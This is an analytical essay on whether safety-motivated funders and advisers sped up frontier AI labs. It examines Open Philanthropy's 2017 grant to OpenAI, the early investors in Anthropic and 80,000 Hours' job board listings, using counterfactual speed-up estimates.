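In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence. One commenter thought this alone meant the grant had paid off. In reply, Will Aldred argued in the forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) that the promise was smaller than it sounded, because the computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow about 311-fold (4.2⁴) in four years, so 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the amount in 2027. OpenAI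 disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024. The promise also came two years after Karnofsky left the board, and nobody has shown that he had anything to do with it.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky gave his most direct public defence of the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Dwarkesh Patel asked him about grants that might do harm. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, but said it was not the only consideration. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

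He then argued that even someone who thought OpenAI harmful might approve of the grant, because much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not accept that the grant had been net negative, though he added "but I don't know". The published transcript garbles the sentence in which he ranks it against Open Philanthropy's other grants, so it is unclear whether he considered it one of the better ones.

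The separation is fair, but it makes the missing results more important. If Karnofsky's work on the board justified the grant, a list of OpenAI's virtues is weak evidence for the grant, because OpenAI might have had them without him. He also told Patel that Open Philanthropy tries very hard to understand the downsides of its largest decisions before making them. It may have done so here, but the grant page contains no sign that it weighed the risk of speeding up AI.

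### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Moskovitz has gone further than Karnofsky and denied that the grant accelerated OpenAI at all. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* page states that he funds the organisation and sits on its board, so he is well informed but not neutral. He wrote that he had reviewed communications from around 2016 and discussed the decision with Karnofsky. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI had launched in 2015, before the grant, which supports his view.

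He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors before 2019. Or its original donors might have given more. Either way, OpenAI would have had its $30 million, so *p* in the speed-up formula, the chance that others would have paid, was close to one.

The other number in the formula is *m*, the months of work that the grant paid for, and there are two rough ways to estimate it. OpenAI has said that its nonprofit received about $130.5 million in donations over the years. Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 23% of that. OpenAI operated purely as a nonprofit for about 39 months, from December 2015 to March 2019, and 23% of 39 months is nine months. The second method uses its costs. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its budget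 that year was around $32 million and the grant would have covered roughly eleven months. Taking *m* as ten months gives these results:

| Chance that others would have paid (*p*) | Expected speed-up, (1 − *p*) × 10 months |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 days |
| 0.95 | 2 weeks |
| 0.9 | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months |

A good deal of evidence supports a high *p*. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Emails that OpenAI later published show that its founders were already discussing a for-profit company with Musk that year, so Moskovitz's alternative was a real possibility. Investors also came quickly once OpenAI accepted outside investment, including Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019.

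The best objection to this came from a forum commenter, who asked why OpenAI would give away a board seat if it had easy alternatives. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to large investors and want good relations with them. He described Altman as relaxed in 2017, inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined. The grant page partly supports his account, because it shows that Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership.

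He also argued, less convincingly, that OpenAI should have been able to draw on the up to $1 billion that its original funders, including Musk, had promised. OpenAI received only about 13% of that sum in donations. Musk gave less than $45 million, according to OpenAI, and left its board in early 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant was more than two-thirds as large as Musk's total donations. When OpenAI needed much more money, it turned to investors instead of collecting on the pledges, which suggests that the pledges were not a dependable reserve.

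The investors who were enthusiastic in 2019 might not have paid in 2017, because by 2019 OpenAI had two more years of results to show them, some of which the grant had funded. One commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With $100 million from other donors, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the grant's $30 million raises it to 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. If OpenAI needed a success to attract investors, the grant could have made a real difference to its future.

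Moskovitz rejected the urn analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious while it was purely a research company, and to raise money it needed some smaller milestones and an investor excited by its story. The analogy does exaggerate how much depends on a single breakthrough. But Vicarious never came close to OpenAI's success, so its experience is better evidence about raising modest sums than about becoming a frontier AI company.

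A *p* between 0.8 and 0.95 seems reasonable on this evidence, which puts the effect of the money at between two weeks and two months. This is small compared with the nine years since, but not negligible.

Moskovitz hopes that the grant actually slowed AI down, and the formula can be extended to include this. Suppose that an earlier turn to investors would have brought in more than $30 million and put OpenAI *s* months ahead of where it was with the grant. Then:

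expected speed-up = (1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × *s*

With *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 10, the two terms cancel when *s* is about 1.1 months. If investors would have put OpenAI further ahead than that, the grant slowed it down on average and kept it a pure nonprofit for longer. This is possible, but Moskovitz offered it as a hope, and Open Philanthropy didn't include it in the benefits it listed in 2017.

### What safety-minded directors could do

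The grant's value also depended on what a director worried about safety could achieve at OpenAI. One piece of evidence is the board's dismissal of Altman on 17 November 2023, although Karnofsky had left two years earlier. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the six directors had deep ties to effective altruism. Toner worked at a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a leading effective altruist organisation. Adam D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

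The directors used their legal power to remove Altman as chief executive. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The board couldn't compel them to stay, and the company was worth little without them. Within days Altman was back, and Toner and McCauley had left the board. Tallinn told Semafor that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended".

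The seat may still have been valuable when Open Philanthropy acquired it. For some days it was unclear whether Altman would return, and a better-prepared board might have prevailed. The dismissal was also an imperfect test of safety oversight. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that worries about product safety had not prompted it, while Toner has said that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Less dramatic influence, such as getting a board to discuss a risk early, leaves little public evidence. Karnofsky's weekly visits between 2017 and 2021, when OpenAI had far less money at stake, may have achieved more than the dismissal did.

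Karnofsky has become less confident in this approach. After he joined Anthropic, he told 80,000 Hours that he had once been very keen on unusual governance structures, partly because few other ways of reducing AI risk had seemed solid. He now sees them as experiments that can go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, though he doesn't consider them useless. He also acknowledged that his family's stake in Anthropic was a legitimate reason to be wary of his judgement.

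### The grant against the yardstick

Open Philanthropy did better at disclosure here than any of DeepMind's backers. At the time, it published the size of the grant, the board seat, and the personal ties, which included a shared house and an engagement, but not how it had handled these conflicts of interest. It also described the benefits it hoped for in enough detail that people could later hold it to account, but it left out the possible harm, which critics cared about most.

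The reporting of results is much weaker, consisting of a podcast answer and a handful of forum comments, all prompted by other people's questions. Neither Karnofsky nor Moskovitz has called the grant a mistake in these remarks. They gave reasons for their view, which partly satisfies the fourth part of the yardstick, but the evidence about Karnofsky's work on the board remains private. He has come to doubt governance structures, but he did not present this in the interview as a lesson from the grant.

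Confidentiality can't excuse all of this, because Coefficient Giving could now answer two of the three questions from 2017 without revealing what happened in board meetings. Those questions were whether OpenAI was still a leading AI group and how far Open Philanthropy agreed with its leaders about risk.

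## Safety-motivated investors in Anthropic

Anthropic started work at the beginning of 2021, founded by people who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela became president. The founding of this rival ended Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board. Much of Anthropic's early money, like some of OpenAI's, came from people worried about advanced AI. This time the funders bought shares, so they stood to become much richer if the company succeeded.

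### The first two rounds

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round on 28 May 2021. In 2022 Anthropic announced a second, more than four times as large.

| Round | Amount | Led by | Other investors named by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124M | Jaan Tallinn | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt |
| Series B, 2022 | $580M | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, James McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

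Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of the best-known figures in effective altruism. Ellison and Singh worked with him in senior roles. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX invested $500 million, which is 86% of the second round and 71% of the two rounds together. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time, so the second round raised about $14.5 million per employee. Anthropic planned to spend the money on large-scale infrastructure for experiments on AI models that need a lot of computing power.

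In the first of the two announcements, Dario Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, although he expected to concentrate on research for the time being. Anyone who invested on those terms knew that capabilities research was part of the plan. Neither announcement included any suggestion that Anthropic would keep its systems weaker than other companies'.

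Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, met Amodei through MIRI. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but in the end gave it nothing. When he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he contacted him immediately. He declined to tell Semafor what he and Amodei had discussed.

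It is less clear how Moskovitz came to invest. One critic has written that Karnofsky advised him to do so. If so, Karnofsky was recommending a company run by his wife and brother-in-law to the donor whose money he helped to give away. Open Philanthropy had disclosed Karnofsky's family ties when it made the OpenAI grant, but a private share purchase has no grant page where such ties could be disclosed.

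### How shares differ from a grant

A grant gives the funder no claim on the recipient's later success. A shareholder owns part of the company, can sell that part for a profit and may be able to vote on how the company is run. Large investors often get a board seat too. Shares can come without some of these rights. FTX's shares in Anthropic, for example, carried no votes.

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 2% of a young company, and later share issues reduce the holding to 1%. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reports for Anthropic, that holding would be worth $9.65 billion. The starting figures are invented, but they give a fair idea of how much a small early stake in such a company can grow. A stake that large can also create a strong conflict of interest. If a new safety law reduced the company's value by 1%, the investor would lose $96.5 million, more than SFF recommended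 in its whole main round of 2026.

This wealth is mostly on paper until the shares can be sold. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A public sale would make it much easier for early investors to turn their holdings into donations.

Tallinn could have asked for a board seat but wanted someone he trusted to take one instead. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024. As with Karnofsky at OpenAI, the influence depended on one person and ended when he left.

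Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created to elect a majority of its directors with the public's long-term interests in mind. Critics complained in 2025 that the trust had used this power to appoint two technology executives, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, whom Anthropic praised for their experience in building large companies. An investor who relied on the trust to put safety specialists on the board would have been disappointed by these appointments, though both men could still turn out to be careful directors.

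### The case for investing

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted his investments to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He defended this approach more fully in a 2025 forum discussion, summarising his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found ordinary venture capital if he had declined to invest. He also said that his donations grow with his wealth, and that they are needed most if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

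The third point treats the shares as a kind of insurance, and an example shows how it works. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. An investor can put $10 million into ordinary shares, which grow to $20 million either way, or into AI shares, which grow to $35 million if progress is fast and fall to $5 million if it is slow. Both choices return $20 million on average. But if a dollar of safety funding does twice as much good when progress is fast, their expected value to safety differs:

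ordinary shares = 0.5 × 20 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 × 1 = 30

AI shares = 0.5 × 35 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 37.5

This strategy depends on the investor being able to sell in time. Tallinn acknowledged that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. Let *q* be the chance of selling soon enough when progress is fast. The AI shares are worth 35*q* + 2.5, which is more than the ordinary shares only if *q* is above about 0.79. Anthropic's shares have risen far more than those in the example, so a much smaller *q* would have justified buying them, though nobody could be sure in 2021 that they would rise so much.

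Supporters also expected benefits from the company itself. In a March 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that some safety problems might appear only in the most capable models, and that some safety methods could be tested only on large ones. Researchers outside the frontier AI companies would have had trouble accessing such models. A careful and successful company might also set norms for the rest of the industry, an effect Amodei has called a "race to the top".

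There is some evidence for both benefits. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for research before offering it to the public. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of stronger models to stronger safety measures. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this, because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit that autumn. But Anthropic had promoted the idea to governments and had a policy that other companies could copy.

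### The case against

Tallinn himself raised the main objection when he told Semafor that a safety-focused company was welcome but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might make everyone go faster.

A long 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum developed this objection, calling Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". They had helped OpenAI build much larger language models, and the essay argued that they then took the same approach at their own company. In spring 2023 Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July it offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it became the first to release an AI agent that could operate a computer's browser.

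The author admitted that his analysis was one-sided and that none of these products was a major advance. He also admitted that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI, but thought this was still not good enough. His evidence shows convincingly that Anthropic competed on capabilities. It is weaker on how much this sped up the whole field, since OpenAI and Google were also competing hard.

Some replies disputed that faster AI progress was always bad. One reader agreed that GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Amodei's team built, had clearly sped up AI progress without directly helping safety. But he thought it was better for such models to come out early, and that there were indirect benefits to having companies aware of the risks in the lead. On that view, the investments could have sped up progress a lot and still not have been a mistake.

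The author also accepted part of Tallinn's defence. He had suggested that Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, but after Tallinn replied, he conceded that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. This is good evidence for a high *p* in the speed-up formula, at least for the first round, which supported Anthropic for about a year before the second. If the probability that others would have funded that round is *p* = 0.9, the expected speed-up is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months for Anthropic, and probably less for the field.

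The argument is harder to make for FTX. Its $500 million was four times the first round, and it arrived before ChatGPT had shown investors how popular a chatbot could be. Google invested $300 million soon afterwards, but the market had changed by then. If FTX's money also paid for a year of work, and *p* was only 0.6, it put Anthropic 4.8 months ahead. Critics who blame Tallinn because he is the better-known AI safety donor may therefore be blaming the wrong investor.

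The early backers may have helped Anthropic in ways that mattered more than their money. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to sympathetic investors helped the company recruit. He also believed that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to have much influence on their early strategy. If he is right, ordinary venture capital would have paid for the same computers, but it might have pushed Anthropic to release products sooner and made it less attractive to safety researchers.

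Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. The formula leaves out these reasons, which hold even if *p* is 1.

Tallinn accepted that it was fair to criticise him if his choice was judged as a policy shared by similar investors rather than as a single act. This is the same problem as that of the ten funders described earlier. Around the time of the investment, he had discussed his worry about signalling approval with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI. He said he still couldn't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

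### What Amodei told investors about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought they had an assurance that the company would build very capable models for safety research but would not release anything that raised the standard other companies had to match. Such a policy would have addressed much of the worry about competition.

After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Moskovitz said publicly that Amodei had given him the impression of a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described talking with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood from the conversation that Anthropic would invest heavily in scale but keep its best models for research, releasing only second-best ones until a competitor had moved ahead. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Singh, the FTX executive who invested in the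 second round, had the same impression.

A researcher who joined Anthropic said he had never thought the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. He had understood its strategy as a vaguer one of thinking carefully about releases and improving capabilities for the sake of safety research. Several Anthropic employees told another forum user that holding back had been a priority in practice for a time but never an explicit commitment.

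Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any such promise. The closest is its March 2023 statement, in which it said it generally withheld capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That remark concerns research papers. Anthropic also promised to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, but left itself free to decide what counts as thoughtful.

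The launch of Claude 3 was the first clear test of the understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. Anthropic advertised the models as setting new industry benchmarks and said the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, beat its peers on most common tests. Some forum users thought it advanced the frontier only slightly, or not at all, so Anthropic may have broken the understanding more plainly through its marketing than through the model itself. Its later releases have made it much harder to defend the company on those grounds.

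Critics have offered explanations ranging from an honest misunderstanding to a lie. Moskovitz and Gwern described similar impressions first-hand, so it is unlikely that either simply misheard. The report about Singh is second-hand and therefore weaker evidence. Deliberate deception is also hard to establish, because Anthropic's first two chatbots fit the policy Gwern described. He rated Claude 2 as substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

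In its 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models might soon be impossible to catch. Some critics saw a contradiction in this, but Gwern disagreed, since a company can build a large lead in private without releasing its best model. The most likely explanation is that Amodei described a real intention and then abandoned it once ChatGPT, released a month after his talk with Gwern, started a commercial race. Even on this charitable reading, Anthropic should have told the people who had relied on that intention that it had changed.

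The investors share some of the responsibility. An assurance given in conversation is hard to enforce, and supporters who thought this one was important could have asked for it in writing. Gwern drew a similar lesson and said he should have read the Responsible Scaling Policy more carefully.

### Anthropic's later positions

That policy originally included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safety measures were inadequate. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one company pauses alone, less responsible ones gain an advantage.

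The 2026 policy reverses supporters' 2022 understanding that Anthropic would let others go first. Under the policy, Anthropic would consider stopping only if it was well ahead, so a company that deliberately stayed in second place would never meet the condition. A pause by one company might indeed achieve little while others carried on. But that was just as true in 2021, and anyone who made this argument then would have had to tell investors that Anthropic's restraint would depend on its rivals.

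Amodei's view of the danger has also changed. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said that if AI proved very hard to make safe, its job would be to "sound the alarm". In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

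The essay is some evidence for the investors' hope that a careful company could influence its rivals. However, Anthropic committed to more scrutiny, while any slowdown still depended on governments or on agreement with other companies.

### The investors' own accounts

Tallinn has gone furthest in judging the results. In 2023, after Anthropic and other companies he had backed declined to sign FLI's open letter calling for a six-month pause, he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than its competitors, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such dangerous systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train new models. He later told Semafor that the crisis at OpenAI that November showed the "fragility" of voluntary governance inspired by effective altruism.

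By this standard, he does well for an investor. Anthropic announced his part in both funding rounds at the time, and he has since discussed the likely harm, reported a disappointing result and answered critics in detail. He also changed his conduct in response to what he learned, moving from trying to influence companies towards asking for legal limits. He has not called the investment itself a mistake, and has explained why not.

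The biggest gap is in timing, because Tallinn's doubts about proliferation became public two years after the first round. In the 2025 discussion, the essay's author suggested that he publish such concerns before investing, so that engineers considering joining a company would know what to watch for. Tallinn replied that he could hardly remember worrying that a startup would do net harm, except in AI. The suggestion is most useful in AI because he does have that worry there.

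Moskovitz's account is less detailed. Anthropic announced his investment in 2021, listing him under his own name rather than Good Ventures. His comment about the frontier was valuable because it showed the public what a major investor had expected and helped others to speak. But he made it only after that expectation seemed to have proved wrong, and a forum user reports that it was later taken down.

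Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's main donor, so it matters who holds his Anthropic shares. He profits from the company's growth if he owns them himself. If a charity owns them, the profit goes to good causes, but the people spending it still have more to give when Anthropic does well. In either case, a full account would state the size of the holding, who controls it and what part its owner plays in grants to organisations that criticise or evaluate Anthropic.

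Bankman-Fried lost control of his investment after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and he was later convicted of fraud. Fortune reports that FTX's stake sold for $884 million in 2024. That figure may not cover every block of shares, but even so it would be a 77% gain on the original $500 million. The proceeds went towards repaying customers, and none went to AI safety. The tie was public from the start, and the rest of the yardstick hardly matters here because the bankruptcy gave creditors first claim on the shares, whatever Bankman-Fried had hoped to do with them.

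## 80,000 Hours and jobs at AI companies

Frontier AI companies need skilled staff as well as money. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good, has for years helped people who worry about AI find jobs at these companies. Since early 2025 it has focused on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

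80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, and its largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Its main advice article on jobs at AI companies, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), discloses this funding in a footnote. The footnote also mentions Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei and her shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not mention Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, whose jobs 80,000 Hours lists on its job board.

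In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) gave these figures for its main services:

| Service | What it does | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Ranks global problems and reviews careers | 6.6 million visits in 2024 |
| Job board | Lists selected vacancies | 5,498 vacancies and 961,519 clicks in 2024 |
| Advising | Gives one-to-one career calls | 1,317 calls in 2024 |
| Headhunting | Sends employers lists of candidates | 491 searches since 2023 |
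| Video | Explains AI risk to a wide audience | 5.1 million views of its first long video |

### How many people found jobs

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had got an opportunity in 2024 that they found on its job board. It thought the true number might be up to three times as high. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that a later survey of 91 employers found around 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come from the board.

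These totals cover every kind of employer, including charities and governments. 80,000 Hours also publishes a table of the organisations that people joined through the board from 2018 to 2024. An outsider would also need to know each person's role to judge the effect on AI, because a security engineer and a product manager at the same company may affect the risks in opposite ways.

80,000 Hours also counts places on MATS, a training programme, as placements, so someone who finds MATS on the board and joins Anthropic a year later may appear in the figures only as a MATS trainee. Berger's comment about MATS alumni at the largest companies suggests that this route matters, but he gave no number.

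### The 2023 letter

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, wrote to 80,000 Hours' staff about jobs they had listed under AI safety. The OpenAI listings included an IT support engineer and a software engineer who would help build and deploy "powerful AI systems and products". The Anthropic listings included a product manager and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian". 80,000 Hours described the vacancies on its job board as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems.

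Ellen argued that OpenAI had drawn Google and others into a race, and that Anthropic was on course to do the same. He guessed that at least half of the job board's readers knew little of this history, and the listings did not warn them. He also thought that real safety work could help a company look careful, resist stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers.

80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job that now looked more focused on capabilities than when it was first listed on the job board. Ellen found that little else had changed, and in February 2024 he published the letter in an essay arguing against doing safety work at AI companies.

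Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original advice article, replied that 80,000 Hours did not think technical safety research at these companies was harmful on balance. He said the main reason for listing non-safety roles was that even these could be the best career step for some readers. His case rested on career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make someone more useful later. A few years in a fast-growing company at the centre of the field provide a lot of it.

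Hilton's argument is plausible for some individuals but a poor fit for a public job board. The company gets the work immediately, while the benefit to safety depends on the person later leaving or changing roles. 80,000 Hours' article warns that colleagues may, for bad reasons, talk new staff out of their concerns, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. A reader who saw an IT support job listed under AI safety would have had little reason to guess that its main purpose might be career capital.

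### The call to drop OpenAI

The dispute grew in July 2024, when forum user Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI roles from its job board. Shortly before, OpenAI had closed its superintelligence alignment team and its non-disparagement agreements had come to light. Raemon argued that the company had shown itself to be manipulative and reckless, and that effective altruist organisations should stop giving it free help with recruitment. He also favoured removing Anthropic, but thought the case was less clear.

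He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. They would need to know the company's internal politics and keep their own judgement under pressure, and he thought people like that would rarely need a job board to find the vacancy. He did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing a long article about the decision, but he complained that the board sent people to OpenAI without the article's caution.

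Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed with part of the criticism. He wrote that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and that he had lost confidence in it to prioritise safety against existential risks. After the previous month's news, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to roles in information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

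He defended the remaining listings by saying that the board gives people access to roles where they can work on a major problem or build career capital, and does not endorse the organisations listed. Some of these roles are at organisations whose missions he disagrees with. He argued that security staff do good work even at a reckless company, because its models should still be protected from theft. He also thought safety roles could be worth filling at a company where safety staff lacked power. The entries for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic already linked to the advice article.

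The distinction between a role and an employer makes sense, and the security example is the best support for it. The distinction works less well when readers skim. One commenter argued that because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good, many readers will take a listing as approval of the company, despite any caveats. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the job board's users interpreted listings that way. Another commenter thought the movement now had to act like a rating agency, especially after so many people had trusted its praise of Bankman-Fried, and that a rating agency is useless if it can't give bad ratings.

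Barnes admitted that the board's general disclaimer had been vague. It mentioned only that there were news stories about OpenAI's safety work. He called his failure to update it "my mistake" and changed it within days. A month later he reported further changes, which Raemon and others welcomed.

### When a safety job serves the product

Raemon also doubted that OpenAI's safety jobs were all really about safety. He guessed there was a 60% chance that one listing, for a researcher in alignment science, was a capabilities job with token references to alignment. The duties included writing training code, running experiments and finding new ways to use language models in alignment research. Much of this work would also be useful in improving a commercial product.

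Barnes answered that he judged these roles mainly by their teams, and did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of the teams to be straightforward lies. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to focus less on safety. Raemon replied that OpenAI had already failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised, so its descriptions were poor evidence.

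Raemon was right about the descriptions, but Barnes's test partly addresses the objection because it depends on what a team publishes. The test still cannot show whether the research makes AI safer or mainly more useful. Alignment research can do both, as the history of RLHF shows.

The board also can't control which job a reader ends up in. 80,000 Hours says it has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles apply for other roles instead. Even a carefully selected list of safety jobs could therefore supply a company with capabilities staff.

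### Would someone else take the job?

A common defence of taking a job at an AI company is that if one applicant declines, the company will hire the next. Let *h* be the amount of work the applicant would do, *n* the amount the next candidate would do, and *r* the chance that the company would fill the job without the applicant. Then:

extra work = *h* − *r* × *n*

Suppose *h* = 1, *r* = 0.95 and *n* = 0.9, meaning the next candidate is nearly as good and very likely to be hired. The extra work is then 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, or about a seventh of one person's output. If good staff are scarcer, with *r* = 0.6 and *n* = 0.8, the extra work rises to 0.52. These values are only illustrative, but they show how much the argument depends on the supply of talent.

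80,000 Hours considers it a weak argument that somebody else would do the job anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that a shortage of talent limits what the companies can do. 80,000 Hours also sees a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would do it.

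The argument is weaker still for the industry as a whole, because the candidate who misses out on the job may join another frontier AI company. If, in the first example, that candidate has an even chance of doing so and would do as much work there, the industry's expected gain is 1 − 0.855 × 0.5, or 0.57 of a person.

Defenders of safety hires argue that few people have both the ability and the commitment to reduce the risk. If the next candidate for a safety role would certainly be hired but would do only 30% as much useful safety work as the better applicant, then 70% of the better applicant's work is additional. Safety specialists can therefore be hard to replace even if product engineers are easy to replace. 80,000 Hours says that safety roles can be very hard to fill because they need skill, a thorough understanding of the risks and sometimes years of experience. But a safety specialist's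 commitment only helps if the company lets them act on it, and several senior OpenAI staff resigned in 2024 because they felt the company wasn't letting them do so.

Raemon expected the average person joining OpenAI to be slightly harmful on balance, but close to neutral because OpenAI would otherwise have hired someone else. Much of his disagreement with 80,000 Hours was about whether it should send people to a company it could not trust.

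Even small effects can add up when one organisation advises many people. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who compared one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at a leading machine learning conference in 2021, an increase of 1/6,000. The adviser thought the harm from this increase was smaller than the benefit of having safety-minded people learn the field, but said that part of the reasoning did not apply to big actors such as major companies or funders. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical work.

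An organisation that places hundreds of people is closer to being a big actor than a single job-seeker is. If it had sent 100 people into capabilities jobs, each adding half a person's work, and progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the equivalent of 50 extra people in a field of 6,000 would speed progress up by 0.8%, or about three days a year. If only 1,000 people drive progress at the frontier, the figure is 5%, or 18 days a year. Both estimates are rough, and safety hires might offset some or all of the harm, but the range is wide enough for the choice of roles to matter.

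### The rewritten advice

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours published a new version of its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote in a forum copy that they had decided to rewrite it in May because the past year's events had made them more concerned about such jobs. Raemon's post came after that decision and so didn't prompt it, though the debate may have affected the wording.

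80,000 Hours' earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, described "many roles" as having a high potential for reducing risks. The first drawback it listed was that the jobs could be extremely competitive. The new version refers to "some roles", and the first drawback it lists is the risk of contributing to AI systems that could cause extreme harm.

The new article is much more cautious about these jobs than the old defence of career capital. It says the "overwhelming majority" of roles at frontier AI companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It advises against jobs in capabilities research, product, marketing, sales, fundraising and general operations unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about it. It still recommends some roles in safety research, governance and security, and tells people who take them to keep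 friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

By July 2025 Barnes described a stricter policy for the board as well, under which it listed no capabilities roles at any frontier AI company. He also said that 80,000 Hours would not list a harmful job in the hope that a reader who took it would do less harm than somebody else, because that was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". This rules out the replacement argument as a defence of the listings. However, he said the board might list a job in which the average new employee would make the world worse, if the board's users were likely to do better because of their background in effective altruism.

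That exception has become harder to justify as the audience has grown. The same month, 80,000 Hours released its video about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI may cause human extinction. An academic who works on AI governance followed the links from the video and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The advice article was much harder to find. Many of the millions of viewers probably knew little about effective altruism or the companies' history. Employers in the later survey also reported more low-quality candidates from the board than in 2024, which is some evidence that its users had changed.

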